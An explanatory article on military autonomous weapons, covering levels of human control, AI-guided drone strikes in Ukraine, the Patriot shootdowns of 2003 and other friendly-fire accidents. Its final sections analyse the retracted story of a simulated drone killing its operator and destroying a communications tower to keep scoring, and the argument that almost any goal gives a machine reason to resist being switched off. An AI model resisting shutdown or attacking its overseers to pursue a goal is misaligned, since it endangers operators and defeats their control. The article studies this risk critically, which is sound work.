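# Can battlefield robots be guaranteed never to turn on their controllers? Testing, human control and the military debate

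## Military robots and who controls them today

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Navies have used guns that fit this description since the early 1980s. In the 2020s, small, cheap computers brought the same ability to drones. Russia and Ukraine have a pressing reason to use it in their war, because both sides jam radio so heavily that many drones lose contact with their pilots before reaching a target.

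Soldiers who have to serve beside military robots, and voters who pay for them, will want to know whether anyone can guarantee that the robots will never turn on their controllers. Defence officials usually answer that armies test their weapons and that a human stays in control.

In Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz argued that an unreliable weapon is by definition a bad one, and that commanders whose lives depend on a weapon have strong incentives to make sure it works. Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor, oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. His argument is a good reason to expect militaries to put effort into testing, but it tells us little about how much that effort can achieve. The Ukrainian defence ministry gave a typical assurance about human control in September 2026, when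 it said that a human makes the decision to use AI guidance on its drones, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. This assurance covers very little by itself, since a human also decides to lay a landmine. How reassuring it is depends on what the person decides and what is left to the machine.

### From finding a target to hitting it

In an attack, a person or machine has to search an area, notice an object, identify it, choose it over other candidates, commit to attacking it, steer the weapon onto it and detonate the warhead. A soldier with a rifle does nearly all of this personally. On a modern drone, software can do any of these steps, and people can hand over some and keep others.

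Recent progress has mostly been in recognising and choosing targets. Horowitz describes how engineers train an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, on a very specific set of images, such as pictures of Russian tanks. After launch, the weapon flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs images through the classifier until it identifies a tank, then attacks. The program has little in common with a chatbot and can run on a circuit board that hobbyists buy.

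Scaleout, a software company in Uppsala, Sweden, has published an account of one such system, which it tested over snow at −18 °C against targets that included a command vehicle. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* gives the figures. The software examines 30 images a second while the drone flies at about 20 metres a second, so the drone moves roughly two thirds of a metre between one image and the next. It can do without a depth sensor, because it can work out distance from apparent size. If an object of real height $H$ fills $h$ pixels in a camera of focal length $f$ (also measured in pixels), its distance is

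$$d = \frac{fH}{h}$$

The software gets the height $H$ from its identification of the object. If $f$ is 1,000, a truck 3 metres tall that fills 30 pixels is 100 metres away. A car half that height fills the same 30 pixels at 50 metres, so a program that mistakes the car for a truck will place it at twice its real distance and steer according to that error.

Even when software does all of these jobs, people have already decided what the classifier learns to look for and where and when the weapon is sent, but they may not have chosen the specific target. Hindustan Times reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous if it selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, so that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the US policy on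 autonomy in weapons, has a very similar definition, and neither definition covers a drone that merely flies itself.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort weapons by where the person stands in relation to this chain, which they call the loop.

With a *human in the loop*, also called semi-autonomous operation, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. American forces tried a version of this in a live-fire test on 13 January 2026 at Camp Blanding, a military range in Florida. One operator assigned objectives to three strike drones running software from the company Auterion and authorised their attacks, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The drones then hit three separate targets at the same time. Auterion's own announcement, in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026), presents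 the ratio of one person to several lethal weapons as the achievement. That ratio also needs watching, because each extra drone leaves the operator less attention for the others.

In supervised autonomy, a *human on the loop* watches while the machine attacks on its own, and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a very large rotary gun that defends warships. Horowitz explains that if too many missiles are coming in at once, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks out and shoots at the incoming threats by itself. The crew can switch it off again, but they turn it on because events have become too fast for them, which limits how well they can supervise it. According to Horowitz, about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons of some kind since the early 1980s.

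With a *human out of the loop*, also called full autonomy, the machine attacks on its own and nobody can watch or stop it in time. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s. It is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead inside that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Its users choose the area and the type of target, and the Harpy looks for radars that are transmitting. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes it as able to attack radars whose locations were unknown at launch.

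A pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead can fire a radar-seeking missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker and destroys the radar it detects. Nobody supervises it after launch. Horowitz nonetheless classes it as semi-autonomous because a person had a particular target in mind, and he considers weapons like it a great improvement on the area bombing of the Second World War. He also points out that the radar might be on the roof of a hospital. Such labels mostly depend on who picked the target. They are a poor guide to whether anyone can call the weapon back, which matters at least as much to people worried about a weapon turning on its own side.

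### Last-mile guidance

Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine are semi-autonomous weapons. An operator finds a target on the video feed and marks it. Software then locks on and flies the drone the last stretch, staying on target if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times reports that both armies now use it routinely and that Ukraine's defence ministry counted a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes during 2026. In trials that September, the ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, sells a bolt-on module from $150 and says it raises hit rates two to five times.

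24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* quotes Major Danylo Polozhukho, who serves in a Ukrainian regiment of unmanned systems. He said his unit's drones can lock onto and track a target automatically and steer themselves over the last metres, but that the unit does not use drones that select and hit targets without an operator.

With a last-mile drone, a person picks the target and the machine finishes the attack. Hindustan Times points out that such a drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that selects its own targets, and differ only in its software and in whether a person made the final decision. Horowitz mentions last-mile weapons that carry a library of targets they may hit. If such a drone lost sight of its tank behind smoke and then locked on to another vehicle from the library, it would be attacking a target its operator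 had not chosen.

### Drones that chose for themselves

On 6 July 2026 about six small fixed-wing Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit an apartment block, and the blast killed three people who had taken shelter there: Oleksiy Svirin, Roman Karpiy and Tetiana Bubynets, who was 19 and studying accounting.

The New York Times investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives reasons to think that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that retails from $249, in the wreckage of drones of this type. Its contents were unencrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and the code that showed what kinds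 of object it was trained to attack.

On this account, the Russian operators chose the petrol station and the software then picked a target there, most likely the propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks; The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to manoeuvre around a building near the station. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the software targeted the three people who died. It may have recognised its target correctly but flown the drone badly. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could correct its course or abort the attack.

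The evidence comes from one side in a war, though much of it is physical. Times reporters photographed Nvidia modules in two wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza points out that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. There is strong evidence that Russia is flying drones built to choose their own targets, but any claim about what this particular drone was aiming at in its last seconds is closer to an inference. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine has been running trials too, and Digital Trends mentions fully autonomous attacks on fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, which a former Ukrainian defence minister said had killed no civilians.

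That claim covers only Russia, and a Ukrainian manufacturer says Ukraine did the same two years earlier. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone maker Aero Center, described a one-off test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front in around ten minutes, then switched to what the developers called "Terminator" mode. They searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

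People chose the area, the time and the operating mode, and left every later decision to the drones, including whether to attack a given shape. Nobody would have known if there had been a loss of control, meaning that a drone no longer behaved as its operator intended and nobody had yet corrected it.

The story rests on the word of one man, who has drones to sell. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) stresses that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Nobody has published footage. The reported result, "a couple of soldiers, one truck", comes from piloted drones that went to look afterwards, so even the developers inferred what had happened from the remains on the ground. The test could plausibly have taken place much as described, since the technology was within reach by then. The death count is harder to rely on because other weapons were also killing people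 in the area.

Kokhanovskyy says the test was not repeated because Ukrainian rules forbid full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. The news agency UNIAN adds a practical reason, which is that sending drones to attack anything in a given area takes careful planning and risks fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces. As Kokhanovskyy describes Terminator mode, a Ukrainian soldier's main protection was being outside the attack area.

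A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 used much the same technical ability under far less demanding conditions. At a winter event in Karlskoga, a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, part of the ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) programme, used Scaleout's software to search a snow-covered test range. It found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware. People had set the mission's parameters, drawn the map it relied on and pressed a button to start it, but the munition itself detected and ranked the objects and carried out the attack.

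TechRadar adds that the drone stayed connected throughout the flight and that a standby pilot never had to take over. The human was therefore on the loop. But the software did not need the connection, and Scaleout advertises its resistance to jamming. If an enemy jammed the same drone over a battlefield, the human would be out of the loop, even with the same software.

All of these drones flew away from their operators, towards enemy-held ground or a cleared range. The US Air Force, however, is buying armed uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Hindustan Times reports that the service ordered two competing designs into production in June 2026 and wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. That October, the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave one of the jets broad tactical instructions in flight, and its onboard software determined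 how to carry them out. The Air Force calls the jets semi-autonomous, and Small Wars Journal says the programme is designed to leave the final decision to use force with a person.

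## What it means for a weapon to turn on its own side

An armed jet that flies beside a crewed fighter has its own side within range for the whole mission. A pilot who worries that the jet might turn on its controllers could be thinking of a broken part, a wrong identification, an enemy hacker or something more like a mutiny. These dangers have different causes, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another. Encrypting the radio link, for example, may keep out a hacker but won't stop a part from breaking.

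### Loss of control and unintended engagement

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre defined loss of control as a machine no longer behaving as its operator intends. Scharre had earlier helped set Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, and wrote the paper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In his account, operators can control a machine effectively without watching it if they can predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including when it will fail, and can correct it if it does something else. Once they lose control, the danger lasts until someone corrects the machine or it stops working.

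This definition does not depend on the machine's motives, or on its having any. A thermostat that heats an empty house all weekend against its owner's wishes is out of control in Scharre's sense. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), however, surveyed the debate about the future of AI in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that "loss of control" typically refers to a takeover by very capable AI systems whose aims conflict with those of people. A general who assures a parliamentary committee that the army has never lost control of a drone may therefore be answering a different question from the one an AI researcher would ask.

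The Pentagon's term, "unintended engagement", describes the attack, regardless of the state of the machine. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 version, which Scharre quotes, covered only force "resulting in damage". Officials dropped those words in 2023, so a missile that misses a friendly jet now seems to count as well.

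A machine can be out of control without attacking anyone, as when an unarmed drone flies off course. People can also carry out an unintended engagement while all their machines are working. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes one from August 2009, when Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all seemed to point to the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised the platoon to fire. The shots wounded two Rangers.

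Unintended engagements include attacks on civilians as well as on one's own side. Fratricide covers only attacks on one's own side, and attacks on the people controlling the weapon are a smaller category within it. Most of the cases that people cite as robots turning on their masters are fratricide at most.

The directive requires designers to minimise failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission. That is not the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never attacking anything, and the policy offers no guarantee. The same glossary entry lists coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks together as causes of failure. That suits a policy meant to cover everything, but a commander choosing safeguards has to consider each cause separately.

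### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Usual cause | Who is against the operators? | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | A part breaks or the code is wrong | Nobody | Maintenance, testing, physical stops |
| Mistaken identity | Software or people classify a friend as an enemy | Nobody | Identification signals, safe routes, a second check |
| Enemy takeover or deception | An enemy sends commands or false data | The enemy | Encryption, tamper protection, cybersecurity testing |
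| Unresponsive machine | A lost radio link, or a frozen or damaged computer | Nobody | Pre-set behaviour for a lost link, limits on time and area |
| Goal-driven attack | Software rates an attack on the operator as a way to reach its goal | The machine, in effect | Choice of goal and of the actions open to the machine |

A weapon with a fault does something that nobody designed it to do. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the problem, even though the date line was well known. A fault has no target, so a faulty gun kills friendly soldiers only if they happen to be where it points, and a simple barrier can be very effective. For example, an interlock, a separate device or circuit that physically prevents an action unless a set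 condition is met, can keep a gun from firing outside its permitted arc, whatever made it swing there.

A weapon can mistake a friend for an enemy even when every component is working, because the friend fits its software's description of an enemy. Scharre cites a study of neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The networks labelled images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, although people saw static or wavy lines. Soldiers know roughly what makes a vehicle look hostile to another soldier. They would find it much harder to avoid setting off a program like this, because they might not be able to see what made them resemble an enemy.

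People make the same kind of mistake. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 from a nearby American carrier and narrowly missed a second. Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

In an enemy takeover, someone deliberately uses the machine to hurt its operators, as they might use a captured rifle. Scharre separates hacking into a system from spoofing, which means sending it false data, and from "behavioural hacking", which exploits its predictable reactions. Two hackers demonstrated hacking into a system in 2015, when they took remote control of the steering, brakes and transmission of cars on the road. Behavioural hacking needs no break-in. An enemy who knew that a weapon dived on any radar of a certain type could switch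 one on beside the weapon's own troops. An enemy might learn what sets a weapon off by recovering its computer, as Ukrainian specialists have recovered unencrypted computers from Russian drones.

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI, treats vulnerability to adversaries as a design problem rather than an operator problem. This is clearly right for hacking, since a soldier at a console cannot fix weak encryption. It is only partly right for behavioural hacking, some of which operators can defeat by varying where and how they use the weapon.

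An unresponsive machine keeps following its last instruction or does whatever its designers programmed it to do when contact is lost. A loitering munition like the Harpy normally flies without supervision, so its silence is a sign of failure only if the operators were counting on being able to recall it. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, with the point that an unresponsive weapon could seriously damage an operation without attacking anyone. Its own side would have to stay out of the area, as it would with a minefield.

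The Pentagon directive deals with this by requiring weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get more input from its operator. If it has lost its radio link, it can only break off. The safeguard therefore has to be on board before launch and keep working when other onboard systems have failed.

"Turning on" someone has something like its everyday meaning only in a goal-driven attack. Suppose designers give software a score to maximise, such as the number of missile sites destroyed, and let it choose its own means. If an operator's order to stop would lower the score, the software could score higher by blocking the order, and attacking the operator would be one way to do that. A much-repeated story about a simulated drone that killed its operator has this structure. Such an attack would not require malice, but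 the software would have to be able to work out how the operator affected its score and have some means of acting on the result. The classifier in a tank-hunting munition could not do this, because it has no representation of its operator.

Most safeguards against the other failures would do little here. Encryption keeps out intruders, but this software would already be part of the system. It could also identify its operator correctly and attack anyway, so identification signals, which prevent weapons from mistaking friends for enemies, would be of little help. Designers would have to rely on the goal they set and the actions they made available, backed by limits that the software could not change.

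Real events can combine several of these failures. If an enemy jams the signal that identifies a friendly aircraft, and a missile battery then shoots the aircraft down, deception has caused mistaken identity. Better encryption might have prevented this, as might the crew waiting another minute.

### Machines designed to refuse

Designers can also build a machine to disobey. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a prototype "ethical governor". According to Popular Science's *The Terminator Scenario*, a robot equipped with it would be unable to carry out a lethal action that broke the rules of engagement, failed to minimise collateral damage or fell outside a legitimate kill zone. Arkin hoped that armed robots might, within certain limits, behave more humanely than soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities.

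Such a robot might seem unresponsive to the soldier giving the order. But its designers and commanders chose the refusal in advance, and it results in no shot, whereas the failures in the table can result in a wrong one. The robot cannot use this veto to pick a target or start an attack. The Pentagon's requirement that a weapon break off when it cannot stay within its limits is a modest version of the same idea.

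A robot's refusal to fire can still get people killed. If the governor wrongly classed an attacking vehicle as civilian, the soldiers the robot was supposed to protect would have no covering fire. A robot that refuses a soldier's order defeats that soldier's intention, which is a loss of control on a literal reading of Scharre's definition, but it carries out the intention of the commanders who approved its rules. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to a particular person or group, and that one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. That seems the best description of this case. It also suggests that a robot may be allowed to refuse to fire but should never be able to refuse an order to stop.

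### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that links a radar and a control station to missile launchers. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on the system in the late 1970s, explains its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A human is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew.

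The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early morning of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew used the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

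The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The inquiry did not find that anything in the Patriot had broken, but the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The board also concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

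The crew also had a poor view of what else was flying because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that coalition aircraft were using. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that if this crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

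US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. It blamed the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account seems better, since tighter criteria or a slower crew might have saved the Tornado even without a working IFF. On either account, this was mistaken identity, and a person had approved the shot. Scharre partly attributes that approval to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

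On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The cause is disputed. Central Command's version also describes mistaken identity, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also designated it a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, then made the same mistake. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Central Command's summary did not explain how so many people had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

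Hawley, who worked on the Army's efforts to prevent a repeat, gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently to get a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, a battalion-level officer, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But in automatic mode a ready launcher will fire at a threat, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. Scharre adds that Army investigators never established why the missile hit White's jet, though the missile's seeker may have picked up the F/A-18 because the jet was nearby.

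If Central Command was right, better identification would have saved White. If Hawley is right, the Patriot was responding to a target that did not exist, and the fault was in a control system that could turn an order to prepare into an order to fire. The term for this in the Pentagon's glossary is "faulty human-machine interaction", which is hard to classify as either a machine fault or a human mistake.

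The investigators also disagreed about blame. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, while Central Command told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley considered that unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

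The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed these incidents and concluded that there was often too little data to pin down the exact causes. It did identify a wider problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose that the system attacks a friendly aircraft on a fraction $p$ of $N$ friendly sorties, and that it also attacks all $M$ enemy missiles. The share of its attacks that fall on friends is then

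$$\frac{Np}{Np + M}$$

Two friendly aircraft were shot down, so $p$ was about one in 20,000. Even at that low rate, two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friends, a share that Scharre says Army investigators called unacceptable. To get the share below 1 per cent with the same traffic, $p$ would have had to be below about one in 450,000. A weapon surrounded by its own side needs to be far more accurate than one that meets mostly enemies, and a test range is unlikely to reproduce the ratio of friends to enemies.

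The Defense Science Board counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. None of the three involved a Patriot attacking its own crew. The Patriot crew fired on the Tornado because they believed it was a missile about to kill them.

### The Oerlikon gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at Lohatla, in South Africa's Northern Cape. Early accounts made it sound like a robot on a rampage. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "wildly swinging computerised" gun that sprayed shells around the firing position until it had emptied two 250-round magazines, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Popular Science later repeated the story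 that the gun had fired all 500 rounds.

Four days after the accident, the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the burst had lasted one-eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). This and the account that the gun emptied its magazines cannot both be true, because it would have had to fire 4,000 rounds a second. Lekota also said that technicians had just finished repairing the gun. It was one of eight standing in a line 20 metres apart, so there were people close by on the same firing line.

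In January 2008 a military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The journalist Neo Semono reported that a link had broken between a selector for the gun's hand motor and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. The investigators also learned of a pin failure on a 35-millimetre gun in another country. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the police had also blamed a mechanical failure, and that both investigations had ruled out a software glitch and human negligence.

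If they were right, this was simply a fault. The gun's computer had not selected the soldiers as targets or mistaken them for something else, so better target recognition would not have saved them. A physical stop on the barrel's movement might have, and so might a rule keeping everyone clear of a newly repaired gun until it had fired safely. Engineers may well have had good grounds for clearing the software, but outsiders have had trouble checking the finding because the military did not publish the full report. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* carried an opposition party's demand that the report be released, made after a later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that it was complete.

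### SWORDS, the Fire Scout and the drone boats

SWORDS was a small, armed, remote-controlled robot on tracks. The US military deployed the first batch to Iraq in 2007 but soon pulled them from action, and a story spread that one had aimed its guns at friendly forces. Popular Science reports that the manufacturer later confirmed several malfunctions but insisted that they had never endangered anyone. The magazine also relays the writer P. W. Singer's account of a SWORDS that began spinning around at a 2006 demonstration, with its machine gun unloaded.

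Neither the rumour nor the denial is strong evidence. The rumour has no named witness, and the denial comes from a company with a commercial interest in making it. Both may describe the same event, since troops who saw a fault swing a gun towards them would think the robot was aiming at them. A soldier back from Iraq told Singer that a different ground robot would sometimes "drive off the road, come back at you, spin around". Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents, and all of them could have happened without a robot choosing a target.

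Popular Science mentions a near miss of another kind in Iraq, where C-RAM, an automated gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, identified an American helicopter as rocket fire and targeted it. The system did not shoot, for reasons that remain unclear, so accident statistics could easily leave out this case of mistaken identity.

The US Navy's Fire Scout, an unarmed robot helicopter, is a clearer example of an unresponsive machine. In August 2010 operators lost all contact with one over Maryland. They had programmed it to return to its launch point if this happened, but it flew towards Washington instead. Officials alerted the air-defence command and readied F-16 fighters to intercept it. After about half an hour the Navy regained control and ordered it home. This account, too, comes from Popular Science and not from a published Navy inquiry. For armed machines, the failure of the return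 program matters more than the loss of the radio link, because designers expect links to fail in war and rely on such programs to limit the consequences.

The Navy also had accidents in 2025 while testing drone boats off California. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled during a test and another had struck it and vaulted over its deck. Some weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water. The captain survived. Reuters attributed the accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, citing people familiar with the programme, whose accounts are weaker evidence than an official finding. The accidents came from faults, perhaps with some confusion between the people and the machines. The capsizing came closer than the Patriot shootdowns to a machine harming its own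 handlers, though the boat was not attacking anything.

Official inquiries support the view that a fault caused the deaths at Lohatla and that mistaken identity caused those over Kuwait. The Fire Scout stopped responding but hurt nobody. None of these accidents was an enemy takeover. The best-known claim of a takeover concerns an unarmed American RQ-170 surveillance drone, which Iran said it had seized electronically in 2011, while US officials blamed a malfunction. The lack of a confirmed takeover among these accidents is weak reassurance, because an army that lost control of a weapon to hackers would have strong reason to keep quiet, as would hackers who hoped to do it again.

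None of the accidents was a goal-driven attack either. That is unsurprising, because nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the machines had software that could identify its operator as an obstacle to a goal. We therefore cannot infer from these accidents how a machine with that ability would behave.

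## Whether a robot could attack its operator to complete its task

The best-known story about a machine of that kind came from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, he described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone hunted surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them, but a human operator had the final say on strikes. The operator sometimes refused. "So what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, as quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*. In his account, the trainers then made the drone lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

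No such test took place. On 2 June the society added a notice to its website saying that Hamilton had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force said it had run no such simulation. The War Zone pointed out that press officers at headquarters might not have heard of an obscure test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. But Hamilton commanded the operations group there, and he also said that nobody had run it. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force may have run, but concluded in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) that there was no evidence for the story once its source had withdrawn it.

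Versions without the correction are still online. The Belarusian broadcaster CTV.by presents the test as real and adds that nobody was hurt. In Mexico, TV Azteca's *Dron operado por Inteligencia Artificial mata a su operador humano* reports what the US military concluded from the test.

When Hamilton retracted his story, he said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That claim about how such machines work could be right even though the story was false.

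### Four premises

For a weapon to attack its operator as a way of completing its task, all of these have to be true:

1. The system chooses actions by their predicted effect on a goal.
2. It represents the operator, or the radio link, as an obstacle to that goal.
3. It is able to act against them.
4. Its training does not exclude every such act.

In an invented example, a drone finds ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and its operator forbids it to attack four of them. Obeying earns 60 points. If the drone may attack whenever nobody forbids it, it could score 100 by preventing the operator from forbidding attacks. A penalty of more than 40 points for killing the operator would make killing them score less than obeying, but the drone could still gain the extra 40 by destroying the communications tower.

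If the drone can attack only after the operator approves, it scores nothing once the operator is silenced. Hamilton's "go/no-go" sounds like this rule, under which the drone would have needed its operator alive to score, and would have needed permission to fire on the operator. The story works only if the drone could fire without approval, in which case the operator's veto depended almost entirely on the radio. The War Zone also asked why designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces when they could block such attacks outright, for example by marking an area on the drone's map as off limits.

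Whether the premises hold depends on the robot's software. A tank-hunting munition has a warhead, and nothing in its training specifically protects its operator. But it does not meet the first two premises, because its software does not represent the operator or predict what would happen if the operator stopped transmitting. The Swedish ALMA drone made a simple kind of choice by ranking the objects it found by value, but it ranked things on the ground in front of it and could include its operator only by mistaking them for a target.

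Hamilton's scenario is not a realistic worry for weapons like these, but they can still kill the wrong people, as one did in Zaporizhzhia. Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, notes in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* that Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use for strikes in August 2026. Thorne argues that such systems need only sensors, recognition software, navigation and a weapon to do harm, and nothing like general intelligence.

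The concern is more serious for a drone trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The software flies a very large number of simulated missions, receives a score for each, and is adjusted towards the behaviour that scored higher. The finished program may be just a set of trained responses, with no explicit predictions, but in familiar situations it will tend to behave as if it were choosing actions for their effect on the score. That is close enough to the first premise for the argument to apply.

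Whether it learns to attack its operator then depends heavily on the simulator. If the simulated world has no operator and no tower, attacking them never earns anything and the software has no way to learn it. Now suppose the simulator includes a tower that missiles can destroy, and the drone goes on scoring after its orders stop. If random manoeuvres hit the tower in one mission out of a million, the chance of at least one hit in ten million missions is

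$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995$$

A single hit on the tower might not change the software much, but each one comes with a higher score, and training reinforces higher scores. So the drone in Hamilton's story is possible if its designers modelled the tower as destructible, rewarded kills made without permission and left the drone free to fire. But they would have a good chance of discovering their mistake in the simulator, where it would hurt nobody.

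A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, could direct drones by reading reports and assigning tasks. It would already be able to represent an operator as an obstacle, because its training text contains many descriptions of people giving orders, changing their minds and switching machines off. Companies also train these models to carry out long tasks, which involves choosing steps based on what they will achieve.

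The third premise then matters most. A model that can only suggest targets to a staff officer could mislead the officer but cannot attack anyone itself, whereas one that can redirect armed aircraft without a second check could attack anyone within their range, including its own headquarters. Its designers cannot list in advance every harmful order it might give, so training can make such orders rarer but is unlikely to prevent them all.

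Simple error is the more familiar danger with these models. Thorne describes a CNN investigation into how, in spring 2026, a US analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when an official caught the mistake.

### Why almost any goal might do

Hamilton's drone had a badly designed scoring system, but some researchers argue that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it cannot do once it is off.

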